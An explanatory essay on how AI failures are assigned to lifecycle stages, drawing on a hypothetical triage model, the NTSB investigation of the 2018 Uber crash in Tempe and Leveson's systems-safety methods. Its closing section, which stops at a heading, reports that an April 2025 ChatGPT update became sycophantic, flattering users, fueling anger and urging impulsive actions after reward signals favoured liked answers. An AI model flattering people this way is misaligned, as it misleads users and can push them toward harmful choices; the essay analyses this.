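# Assigning an AI failure to a lifecycle stage when its causes span several

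## What it means to assign a failure to a lifecycle stage

An AI system's lifecycle is the sequence of stages in its development and use, including planning, data collection, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. When a system contributes to harm, the people who record the incident often give it a stage label, which names one of these stages. The label should show where the failure belongs, but "belongs" can mean several things.

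In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage model, software that scores emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The vendor trained it on records from three hospitals that send kidney-dialysis patients straight to a separate ward, so the records include almost no dialysis patients. At the hospital that bought the model, these patients come in through the emergency department. A man on dialysis arrives with a bloodstream infection. The model scores him as low priority, he waits five hours, and he ends up in intensive care. The hospital then changes a setting so that a nurse sees every dialysis patient first, whatever the score.

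Four people fill in the incident form. They agree on every fact, but each names a different stage, and all four are right. The vendor's data engineer writes "data collection" because the gap in the records arose there. The vendor's head of testing writes "evaluation" because her team measured accuracy across all patients together and never by group. The hospital's safety officer writes "operation" because the model was in daily use when the patient was harmed. The IT manager writes "deployment" because he fixed the problem by changing how the hospital had configured the model.

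The engineer named the stage of origin, where a contributing factor entered the system. The head of testing named a stage of missed detection, where a check could have caught the problem but did not. The safety officer named the stage of harm, which the system was in when the harm occurred, and the IT manager named the stage of remedy, where someone applied a fix. One incident can have several origins and several missed detections. For example, the hospital could have run the model on its own past patients before switching it on. The remedy can also come at a stage far from the origin, as it does here.

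In most disputes over which label is correct, people confuse these senses, and so do researchers who have thought hard about the matter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, study AI agents that operate ordinary software by clicking, typing and running commands. They insist that where a failure becomes visible is a separate question from where its enabling condition entered. But their rule assigns a problem to the first stage at which it either entered or could still have been constrained, and those can be different stages. Suppose a company gives an agent permission to delete files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones. The excess permission entered at deployment, but the developer could have constrained the problem earlier by training the agent to ask before deleting anything. The first criterion therefore gives deployment, and the second gives "creation",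 their name for the work before release. Chen and colleagues offer the scheme only as a heuristic and warn that real incidents will not fall into neat classes.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) similarly conflates origin and remedy. It sorts the sources of AI risk by the lifecycle stage at which to address them, but explains the sorting largely by when the problems arise. For the triage model, the time to address the problem is different from the time it arose.

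### How the main schemes divide the work

Three lifecycle schemes are common reference points. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets out seven phases in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in May 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a slightly modified OECD model in its AI Risk Management Framework, as NIST's *Audience* (2023) explains. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has eight stages.

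| Work | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding what to build | Plan and design | Plan and design | Inception; design and development |
| Gathering data | Collect and process data | Collect and process data | No separate stage |
| Making the model | Build or adapt models | Build and use model | Design and development |
| Checking it | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Verify and validate | Verification and validation |
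| Releasing it | Make available for use/deploy | Deploy | Deployment |
| Running it | Operate and monitor | Operate and monitor; use or impacted by | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation |
| Ending it | Retire/decommission | No separate stage | Retirement |

Some of these stages cover more than their names suggest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) splits planning into a "value proposition" stage, for deciding whether adding an AI component beats the status quo, and a "problem formulation" stage, for turning an organization's needs into technical choices. In the triage case, problem formulation would include defining "urgent" in numbers, perhaps as admission to intensive care within a day. The paper defines data collection to include both the sampling and labeling choices a developer makes and the earlier choices the developer implicitly accepts.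 The vendor's gap is of the second kind, since the vendor adopted three hospitals' way of routing dialysis patients and nobody decided to leave those patients out.

How finely a scheme divides the lifecycle affects any count made with it. The OECD's 2019 text had two levels, with four phases at the top, the first of which covered planning, data and model building. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) maps its governance tasks onto those four phases. The OECD (2024), reviewing the Recommendation after five years, judged a single-level list to be "substantively the same but clearer". That is true of the list as a description, but a database that used the top level would have put a bad definition of urgency, a gap in the records and a badly fitted model under one heading before the change and under three after it.

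### Where the boundaries move

Sources disagree most about where evaluation belongs. The OECD and ISO/IEC give it its own phase before release. NIST's figure does too, but NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* spreads testing over the whole lifecycle, from checking the assumptions behind a design to tracking errors in a running system. Schnitzer and colleagues merge evaluation with deployment. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), a questionnaire for organizations built on NIST's framework, groups evaluation with data collection and model building. The US Food and Drug Administration's *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* puts validation before deployment and the evaluation of real-world performance in a separate phase afterwards. So the vendor's failure to test on dialysis patients counts as an evaluation fault, a deployment fault or a model-building fault,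 depending on which document is used.

Use before general release is also hard to assign to a stage. NIST lists piloting as a deployment task. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compares the OECD and NIST model with OpenAI's 2022 description of its lifecycle, which puts private betas and pilots under deployment, but red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and user testing under evaluation. Yet a private beta and a round of user testing may involve the same few dozen people doing much the same things. Use inside the company is even harder to place. If a developer's engineers write code with an unreleased model, they are using it, but they may also regard that use as a test. The OECD's phrase "make available for use" doesn't specify who the users must be.

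Deployment can also happen twice. In a comment on NIST's draft, the Center for Inclusive Change proposed dividing it into the vendor's release to the market, the buyer's procurement, and the buyer's own deployment. The center's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle* fits the hospital case well, because the label "deployment" alone leaves unclear whether the vendor or the hospital made the mistake.

Sources also assign changes to a model after release to different stages. ISO/IEC 22989 defines continuous learning as incremental training during the operation phase, so training can take place in a stage whose name does not mention it. *Fair by design* (2024) includes model updating in deployment, while NIST places recalibration mainly in operation. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) places replacing a model with a more advanced version under maintenance, but reports that the ISO/IEC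 standard places it under retirement.

These choices matter because retraining can create new faults. A course text on the European Commission's code platform, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, distinguishes incremental updates from rebuilding a model from scratch. Incremental updates are faster, but they risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. If the vendor adds dialysis records through an incremental update and the model gets worse at scoring children, the new fault comes from training, even though the system has been in operation throughout.

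The OECD text describes its phases as iterative and "not necessarily sequential". Christopher Burr and David Leslie, in an appendix to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), write that each stage "shades into its neighbours", and they offer the three broad stages of design, development and deployment as a useful heuristic. They meant the stages as a guide to organizing work, but an incident form that allows only one answer requires sharper boundaries between stages than that purpose does.

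### Training, prompts and settings

The triage model does a single task, and the schemes fit it fairly well. Describing large language models, which power chatbots and most AI agents, takes some more terms.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied body of data, and in doing so picks up general knowledge, skills, and many habits of the people who wrote the text. The result is usually a foundation model, which a draft ISO/IEC amendment on generative AI (2025) defines as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts it toward the kind that score well. Both phases change the model's weights, the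 numbers inside it that determine how it responds.

A system prompt is a standing set of written instructions that a product gives the model along with whatever the user types, such as an instruction to answer only questions about billing. Someone can rewrite it in a minute and change the product's behavior immediately, without changing the model's weights. Deployment settings are everything else about how an organization connects the model to the world: which files and tools it can reach, what it may do without asking, which filters check its output, and when a person has to approve an action. For Chen and colleagues, deployment consists of connecting a model to tools and permissions, and they point out that the same model carries different risks once it has real authority.

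Different parties usually control these things. The model developer runs pretraining and most post-training, although some developers let customers fine-tune. The product builder, who may be a separate company, writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. The deploying organization, such as a hospital or a bank, decides which staff use the product, with what permissions and under whose supervision. A company that offers the public a chatbot built on its own model fills all three roles. Where the roles are separate, NIST warns that an outside supplier's technology may be opaque to the buyer, and that supplier and buyer may tolerate different levels of risk.

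The general schemes blur many of these distinctions. The OECD's phase for building or adapting models includes both pretraining and post-training, so a reader can't tell from the label "training" which one went wrong. A system prompt doesn't clearly belong to any stage, because the person who wrote it sees it as part of the product's design, while the engineer who has to change it sees it as a deployment setting.

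### Root causes and contributing factors

Even if everyone agrees to record only the stage of origin, they still have to decide which cause's origin to use, because the dialysis patient's long wait had more than one.

A contributing factor is a condition that helped bring an incident about, whether or not it was the only one or the deepest. A root cause is the cause that an investigation names as fundamental. In practice, it is usually the point where the investigators stopped asking why. The man got a low score because the training records held almost no dialysis patients. Those patients were missing because the three hospitals that supplied the records send them elsewhere. The vendor used those hospitals perhaps because they were the ones willing to share records. Nobody noticed that this left a group out because the product plan never listed the patients it had to cover. Investigators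 who stop at the first of these causes will name a data problem, while those who continue to the last will name a planning problem. The incident itself doesn't determine where to stop, so investigators tend to stop where they find something they can change or where their authority ends.

The but-for test gives no reason to prefer one of the three factors over another, although it looks more objective. Under this test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If the records had included enough dialysis patients, the model would probably have scored the man correctly. If results had been broken down by group, the vendor would probably have found the fault before selling the product. If the hospital's nurse-first rule had been in force that evening, the score would not have mattered. All three factors therefore count as causes.

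The test can also miss real causes. If a faulty cable had also been sending the model wrong blood-pressure readings, bad enough to produce a low score on their own, the man would still have waited if only the cable or only the gap in the data had been fixed. Neither factor would pass the test, though together they would fully account for the failure.

Schnitzer and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by speaking of root causes in the plural. Their example is a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars that performs worse on people with darker skin. The cause may be bias introduced when the training data was collected or prepared, or it may be design decisions such as the choice of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). They add that some problems, such as a developer's poor understanding of the data, belong to several stages at once. Researchers in systems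 safety go further and object to searching for a single root cause.

### The case for stage labels

Even so, people who run AI systems have good reasons to want the labels. The most practical is that labels help direct a problem to somebody who can work on it. A hospital cannot retrain the vendor's model, and the vendor's data engineers cannot change the hospital's settings. Schnitzer and colleagues built their taxonomy to show when, how and by whom a problem should be treated. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, likewise hope that classifying failures will make it simpler to choose a response. They also repeat a common claim from software engineering, that an error costs ten times more to fix at each successive stage. If that is even roughly right, it is useful to know which early stage faults keep coming from. The triage case fits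 the rule poorly. The late fix was a change of setting, while an early fix would have meant finding more hospitals to supply records, although the late fix protects patients at only one hospital.

Labels also make it possible to count failures. Two hundred incidents with the same label may point to a weakness across an industry that one mislabeled patient would not reveal. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages* already counts AI governance documents by the stages they cover, and finds that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation.

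A stage label can also help identify who is responsible for a failure. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* holds that each participant should answer for a system according to its role, its context and its ability to act. The stage is a reasonable first guess at the role. NIST lists the people who typically do the work of each stage, and recommends keeping those who build a model separate from those who verify it. In an organization that follows this advice, the labels "model building" and "evaluation" point to different people.

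These uses call for different senses of the label. Sending a problem to the right team requires the stage of remedy, while deciding who should answer for it requires the stages of origin and missed detection. Counting can work with any of the four senses if everyone who fills in the form uses the same one. Scott and Yampolskiy use the label for the stage that introduced the failure, and they allow several tags per case. They assign design, development and operation to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, but only "testing" to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. By their definition, the failure was introduced during testing. A reader who saw only the tag might just as well conclude that testing should have caught the fault, or that the car was being tested when it hit the pedestrian.

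## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the case against a single root cause

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Scott and Yampolskiy gave this crash a single tag, "testing". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to apply every sense of a stage label to the crash.

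The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. It drove itself around a fixed 11.2-mile loop. One employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. The car was doing 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from the left. Hard braking from that speed would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, so there was enough time to stop, but the software never predicted her path correctly.

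The software predicted an object's path from its past movements and a goal that depended on its class. It gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier movements. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal. The software could still use the person's speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

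| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
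| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

So for four seconds, the software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

The software then held back the brakes for one second, by design. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they built in a pause whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the car's maximum, or for a very abrupt onset of braking. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had to take over, although no sound alerted her. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the software would apply it. Otherwise it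 would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove a standard Volvo XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

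The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final downward look began six seconds before impact and lasted five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs show no interaction. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

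### Uber's management and Arizona's rules

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 it removed the second person, leaving one operator to do both jobs. A new tablet had made logging easier, and with one person per car the company could run more cars.

A camera filmed the operator's face throughout, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the same loop 73 times. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

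Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. The company knew about jaywalkers. It trained operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, and operators said they routinely met real jaywalkers. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, but nobody had added jaywalking to the goals the software could assign.

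Arizona did not require a company testing with a person in the car to apply, describe its safety plan or submit any statement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate those it received.

### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed five contributing factors. Three were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient protection against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other two were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient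 oversight.

The software is missing from that statement, except as something whose risks Uber failed to assess. Its changing classifications, its braking pause and the disabled Volvo system appear in the NTSB's numbered findings, as limitations or as decisions that raised the risk. Sorted by stage, with the six factors from the statement first and four from the findings after them, the crash looks like this:

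| Factor | Origin | Missed detection | Harm | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator looking at her phone | Operation | Operation: supervisors rarely watched the videos | Road testing | Operation: a camera that reports wandering eyes |
| Weak risk assessment | Planning | Planning: no dedicated safety manager | Road testing | Planning: a new safety department |
| Weak oversight of operators | Operation | Operation: 18 known phone violations | Road testing | Operation: reports sent straight to supervisors |
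| Little protection against complacency | Planning | Operation: the same 18 violations | Road testing | Operation: two operators, shorter shifts |
| Woman crossing outside a crosswalk | None | None | Road testing | None: the city removed a brick path |
| Weak state oversight | None | None | Road testing | None by late 2019 |
| No jaywalking goal; movements ignored after reclassification | Design | Evaluation: about 50,000 earlier runs | Road testing | Design: both changed |
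| Pause before emergency braking | Design | Planning: no full review of safeguards | Road testing | Design: pause removed |
| Volvo braking switched off | Design | Planning: no full review of safeguards | Road testing | Design: new radar frequency |
| One operator instead of two | Operation | Planning: no full review of safeguards | Road testing | Operation: second operator restored |

Several entries are debatable. Someone could file the disabled Volvo braking under deployment, since it concerned how Uber fitted its system to a particular car. The harm column has the same entry all the way down, so it cannot separate one factor from another, and the entry is itself ambiguous. To Uber's engineers the drive was an evaluation, while for the operator it was an ordinary shift. Two factors have no lifecycle stage at all, because a pedestrian and a state government are not phases in the making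 of a driving system. (The brick path was a decorative pattern on the median that looked like a walkway. The city replaced it with rocks.)

Someone entering the crash in a database that allows only one label could justifiably choose "operation", based on the NTSB's probable cause, or "design", based on the same investigation's findings about the software.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble starts before anyone picks a label, because traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of events in which one broken part or human error leads to the next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she instead treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe as long as something keeps its behavior within certain limits, which she calls safety constraints. For example, the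 pressure in a reactor must never exceed a set value. For a self-driving car, one constraint would be that it must always be able to stop before reaching a person.

A control loop enforces a constraint. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to the process it controls, such as a reactor or a car, and sensors send back feedback about the process. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, its current picture of the state of the process. In a person this is a mental model, and in a program it may be a set of stored variables. The controller chooses its commands based on this model, so if the model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions exactly and still cause an accident. The model may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback may be missing, incorrect or late.

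Leveson's slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, describe a 2012 landing in Moscow in which the software's process model and the pilots' understanding were both wrong. A Tu-204 airliner touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The software's process model therefore still had the plane in the air, and the software blocked reverse thrust. The pilots assumed that thrust reversal was under way as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up and hit a highway embankment.

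Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), stacks such loops in a hierarchy. Managers control operators through rules, training and supervision, and regulators control companies through permits and inspections. Like a program, these people have process models and need feedback. A loss occurs when the whole structure fails to enforce a safety constraint. A broken part can cause that failure, so STAMP includes the older explanation and adds others.

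CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the investigation method built on the model. Leveson illustrates it with the 2014 explosion of a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. She lists the physical events and draws the control structure, from the reactor up to the government inspectors. For each controller, she then asks what it did or failed to do, what it believed about the plant, and why its actions made sense given those beliefs. The operators at Moerdijk heated a reactor that was already too hot. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the startup was going too slowly, and, like everyone else at the plant, believed that the chemicals involved could not react with each other. Finally, she looks for conditions that affected several controllers together, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.

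Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The first level, "what", covers the events that directly produced the loss. The second, "who" and "how", covers the conditions behind those events, such as a flawed design or an operator who missed a warning. The third, "why", covers the systemic factors that let those conditions arise, including overconfidence, missing feedback and badly managed change. First-level events are usually unique to one accident, while third-level factors recur across an organization or an industry, so Leveson expects the largest safety gains from work on the third level.

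### The same analysis on the Tempe crash

In Tempe, the driving software was the controller closest to the car. Its sensors were working, and the car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software's process model was wrong because its designers had given it no way to represent a person crossing mid-block. It labeled the pedestrian a "vehicle" or "bicycle" instead, and each time it changed the label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

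The operator was a second controller, whose feedback came mainly from watching the road through the windshield. A CAST investigator would ask why looking away seemed safe to her. The NTSB did not establish what she believed, but after 73 trips around the same loop, she may have come to trust the automation. She also got no signal when the braking pause began, even though the design depended on her at that moment. The NTSB gives Uber's reason for the pause but not for the missing signal, and a CAST investigator would have gone back to the engineers to ask for one.

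Uber's supervisors controlled the operators but seldom watched the cabin videos, which could have given them plenty of feedback. The state had authority over the companies but received almost no information about their testing.

Together, these loops show that decisions the stage table lists in separate rows depended on each other. The engineers could justify the braking pause if an attentive operator was ready to brake. The managers could justify dropping the second person if the car rarely needed rescuing. Switching off Volvo's braking was tolerable if the new software or the operator would brake in its place. Each decision relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened, and nobody at Uber was responsible for checking them together. Labeling any one of these decisions "design" or "operation" leaves out that dependence.

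The three levels explain why labels do this. Second-level conditions fit lifecycle stages fairly well. For example, ignoring an object's past movements is a design fault, and watching a phone is an operational one. But the lack of a safety division weakens a company's design, testing and operation all at once, so "Planning" is a poor name for it in the table.

The NTSB's report already contains most of what a control analysis would find. Without using STAMP, the NTSB argues at length that the danger of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain. The format of the probable cause, a single sentence about one person, leaves this material out, and a database with one field for the lifecycle stage would do the same.

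### Three arguments against a single root cause

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Jens Rasmussen points out that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop the analysis. He observes elsewhere that, in practice, the analysis typically stops at a human error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver. Leveson's explanation is that operators are almost always somewhere in the chain of events, so an investigator can always choose something they did as the cause. She borrows the phrase "root cause seduction" from the organizational researcher John Carroll to describe the appeal of a single cause, which gives an illusion of control. She adds that a single cause can also serve powerful interests that would rather see someone else blamed.

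Deadlines and limited resources also often restrict the depth of an investigation, and investigators tend to find what they look for, according to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). In Tempe, an investigator who stopped at the operator's phone use would record an operational failure. An investigator who asked "why" once more would find the unwatched cabin videos, and asking again would lead to the company's lack of a safety manager.

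The argument about ranking is harder to answer. Even if investigators have found every factor, the but-for test can't show which is most important because, as in the triage case, several factors pass it. An attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or softened it. Volvo's braking avoided it in most simulations. When Uber reran the crash with its revised software, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Without a formula for dividing credit among joint causes, these facts give no basis for ranking the operator above the software. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, concludes that accidents have no root or primary cause.

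The braking pause shows how the test can mislead in the other direction. Uber's design also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the permitted rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software registered the emergency. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once, under those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. If braking could also have built up four times as fast, as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph. Someone who tested the pause alone would conclude that it hardly mattered, even though it mattered a good deal in combination with the limit on braking buildup, which few people would think to list as a cause.

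Leveson's main argument is that a loss can occur even when every part works as intended. At Moerdijk, a protective device closed, as it should have, to keep liquid out of the gas flare, but this also trapped gas in a reactor whose pressure was already rising. Nothing physical failed until the vessels burst. The Tempe software was also doing what its engineers had specified when it held back the brakes. On a form that requires naming the failed component, the accurate answer in both cases is close to "none". The fault lay in a combination of specifications, each of which had a reason behind it.

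Richard Cook's short paper *How Complex Systems Fail* takes this further. As recounted in *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations*, a post on the software-reliability blog Surfing Complexity, Cook holds that complex systems always contain many hidden faults and keep running because people and machines compensate for them. An accident happens when several faults combine in a way that the usual defenses do not cover. The post concludes that removing one combination achieves little, since the next accident will probably involve another, and recommends studying and strengthening the ways people normally keep the system working.

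Contrary to the blog's prediction, the same accident can happen again when the first investigation leads to too little change. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought in by an assistant, and that double-checking had failed. The hospital responded with a training program, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. Peerally and colleagues say that similar events often recur in the same or similar organizations.

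They attribute this partly to the name "root cause analysis", which suggests a single cause, and partly to how hospitals carry it out. Local staff without specialist training usually investigate, and they have 60 days in Britain or 45 in the United States. They may stop at a cause that suits everyone, and they often settle for weak remedies such as reminders. Equipment suppliers also make some of the relevant decisions, but the hospital cannot direct them, so the investigators assign the responsibility to their own organization. A hospital investigating the triage model would likewise be unable to direct its vendor.

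### Replies in defense of root cause analysis

Defenders of root cause analysis can fairly say that much of this criticism misrepresents the method. The accident investigation guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which Surfing Complexity quotes at length, says that adverse events have many causes, that operator error is rarely acceptable as the sole explanation, and that root causes lie mostly in management, planning and organization. Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis a promising technique that hospitals apply badly. An investigator who followed the British guide in Tempe would have looked for causes well beyond the operator's phone use.

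That answers the complaint about a single cause better than it answers Leveson's argument. The guide still defines a root cause as an initiating event or failing that leads to all the others, and compares the sequence to falling dominoes. In Tempe, Uber's poor safety culture might be the root cause of the company's decisions, but it does not explain Arizona's rules or the woman's decision to cross. The domino model also cannot represent two reasonable decisions that are dangerous only in combination.

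Investigators can choose what to fix without naming a deepest cause, which answers the more practical objection that they have to prioritize. They do need priorities, because no agency can act on forty factors and a list without an order may lead to no action. The NTSB issued six recommendations: two to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but directed no recommendation at operators. The federal regulator received two, although it does not appear in the statement of cause. The NTSB evidently ranked remedies by what they could prevent across the industry, independently of its ranking of causes.

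Courts, however, have to decide who is liable, and an investigation that finds only many interacting influences is little help to a judge. Peerally and colleagues agree that it is wrong to leave accountability out when someone has behaved recklessly. Usually, one body investigates the causes and another decides liability. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. In England too, according to a Royal Society guide to collision evidence for judges, experts reconstruct what happened and the judge or jury decides who is legally responsible. Courts' need for a verdict is therefore a weak reason for a safety database to record a single cause, though it is a better reason to record who controlled what, which a court could use as a starting point.

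The strongest reply is that looking for many causes takes a lot of work and can lose focus. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on accident investigation, reports that charting events and causal factors in detail takes a great deal of labor and wide knowledge, including knowledge of how each organization's management works. CAST requires at least as much of that knowledge. It can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has to do anything. An engineer can't act on a third-level cause like "inadequate safety culture" until somebody turns it into a specific control, such as a rule that a named safety manager must approve any reduction in the number of people in the car. Leveson writes that in other industries her methods have proved cheaper than the standard ones, especially with experience. But that claim is more about analysis before an accident than investigation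 after one, and she asks for further comparisons.

### How well the methods compare in tests

*Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, RAC Foundation, 2019) applied eight methods to the Tempe crash and judged them on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria. It recommended AcciMap, which charts the decisions and events at each level of a system, together with an Actor Map of the people and organizations involved. Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* says that these charts move attention away from the driver and pedestrian toward wider influences that were necessary for the collision. This is evidence that a systems method changes what investigators look at, but weaker evidence that the method is better, because the ratings rest on expert judgment, as the 2019 report acknowledges.

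Leveson's best evidence comes from a fertilizer plant. Jamal and colleagues (2022) gave the same plant design to two expert teams. One used STPA, the counterpart of CAST for finding hazards before an accident. The other used HAZOP, a long-established method in which a team considers what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature deviated from the plan. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team, which did not know about the fire, found the problem with less than half the people and less than half the time. This shows that a control model can reveal flaws in automation that another good method misses. But the study covers only one plant, and HAZOP is not root cause analysis, so it does not show whether CAST would do better than a careful root cause investigation of the same accident.

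*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* finds few studies of how useful different causal analysis methods are, and says that the two it singles out focus on which factors each method can capture. None of these studies counts later accidents. Peerally and colleagues report that few studies have examined whether the fixes hospitals identify through root cause analysis work, and that estimates of the share carried out range from 45 to 70 percent.

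## Two ChatGPT faults: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, builds the product and runs it. There is no separate vendor or buyer, so a disagreement about which stage failed can't become one about which company failed. OpenAI has published investigations of two faults. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025 OpenAI noticed its models mentioning goblins more and more often. No outside body investigated either fault the way the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, so most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, with some from press reporting.

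### What went into the April 2025 update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

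The update changed the model's post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's engineers usually test small changes to post-training separately, then merge the promising ones into a single update.

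In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to ChatGPT, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

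A few days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, report that the company reached a similar conclusion internally, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All of these explanations point to post-training, but they differ over whether one signal or the mixture of signals was at fault.

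### Why the causes multiply

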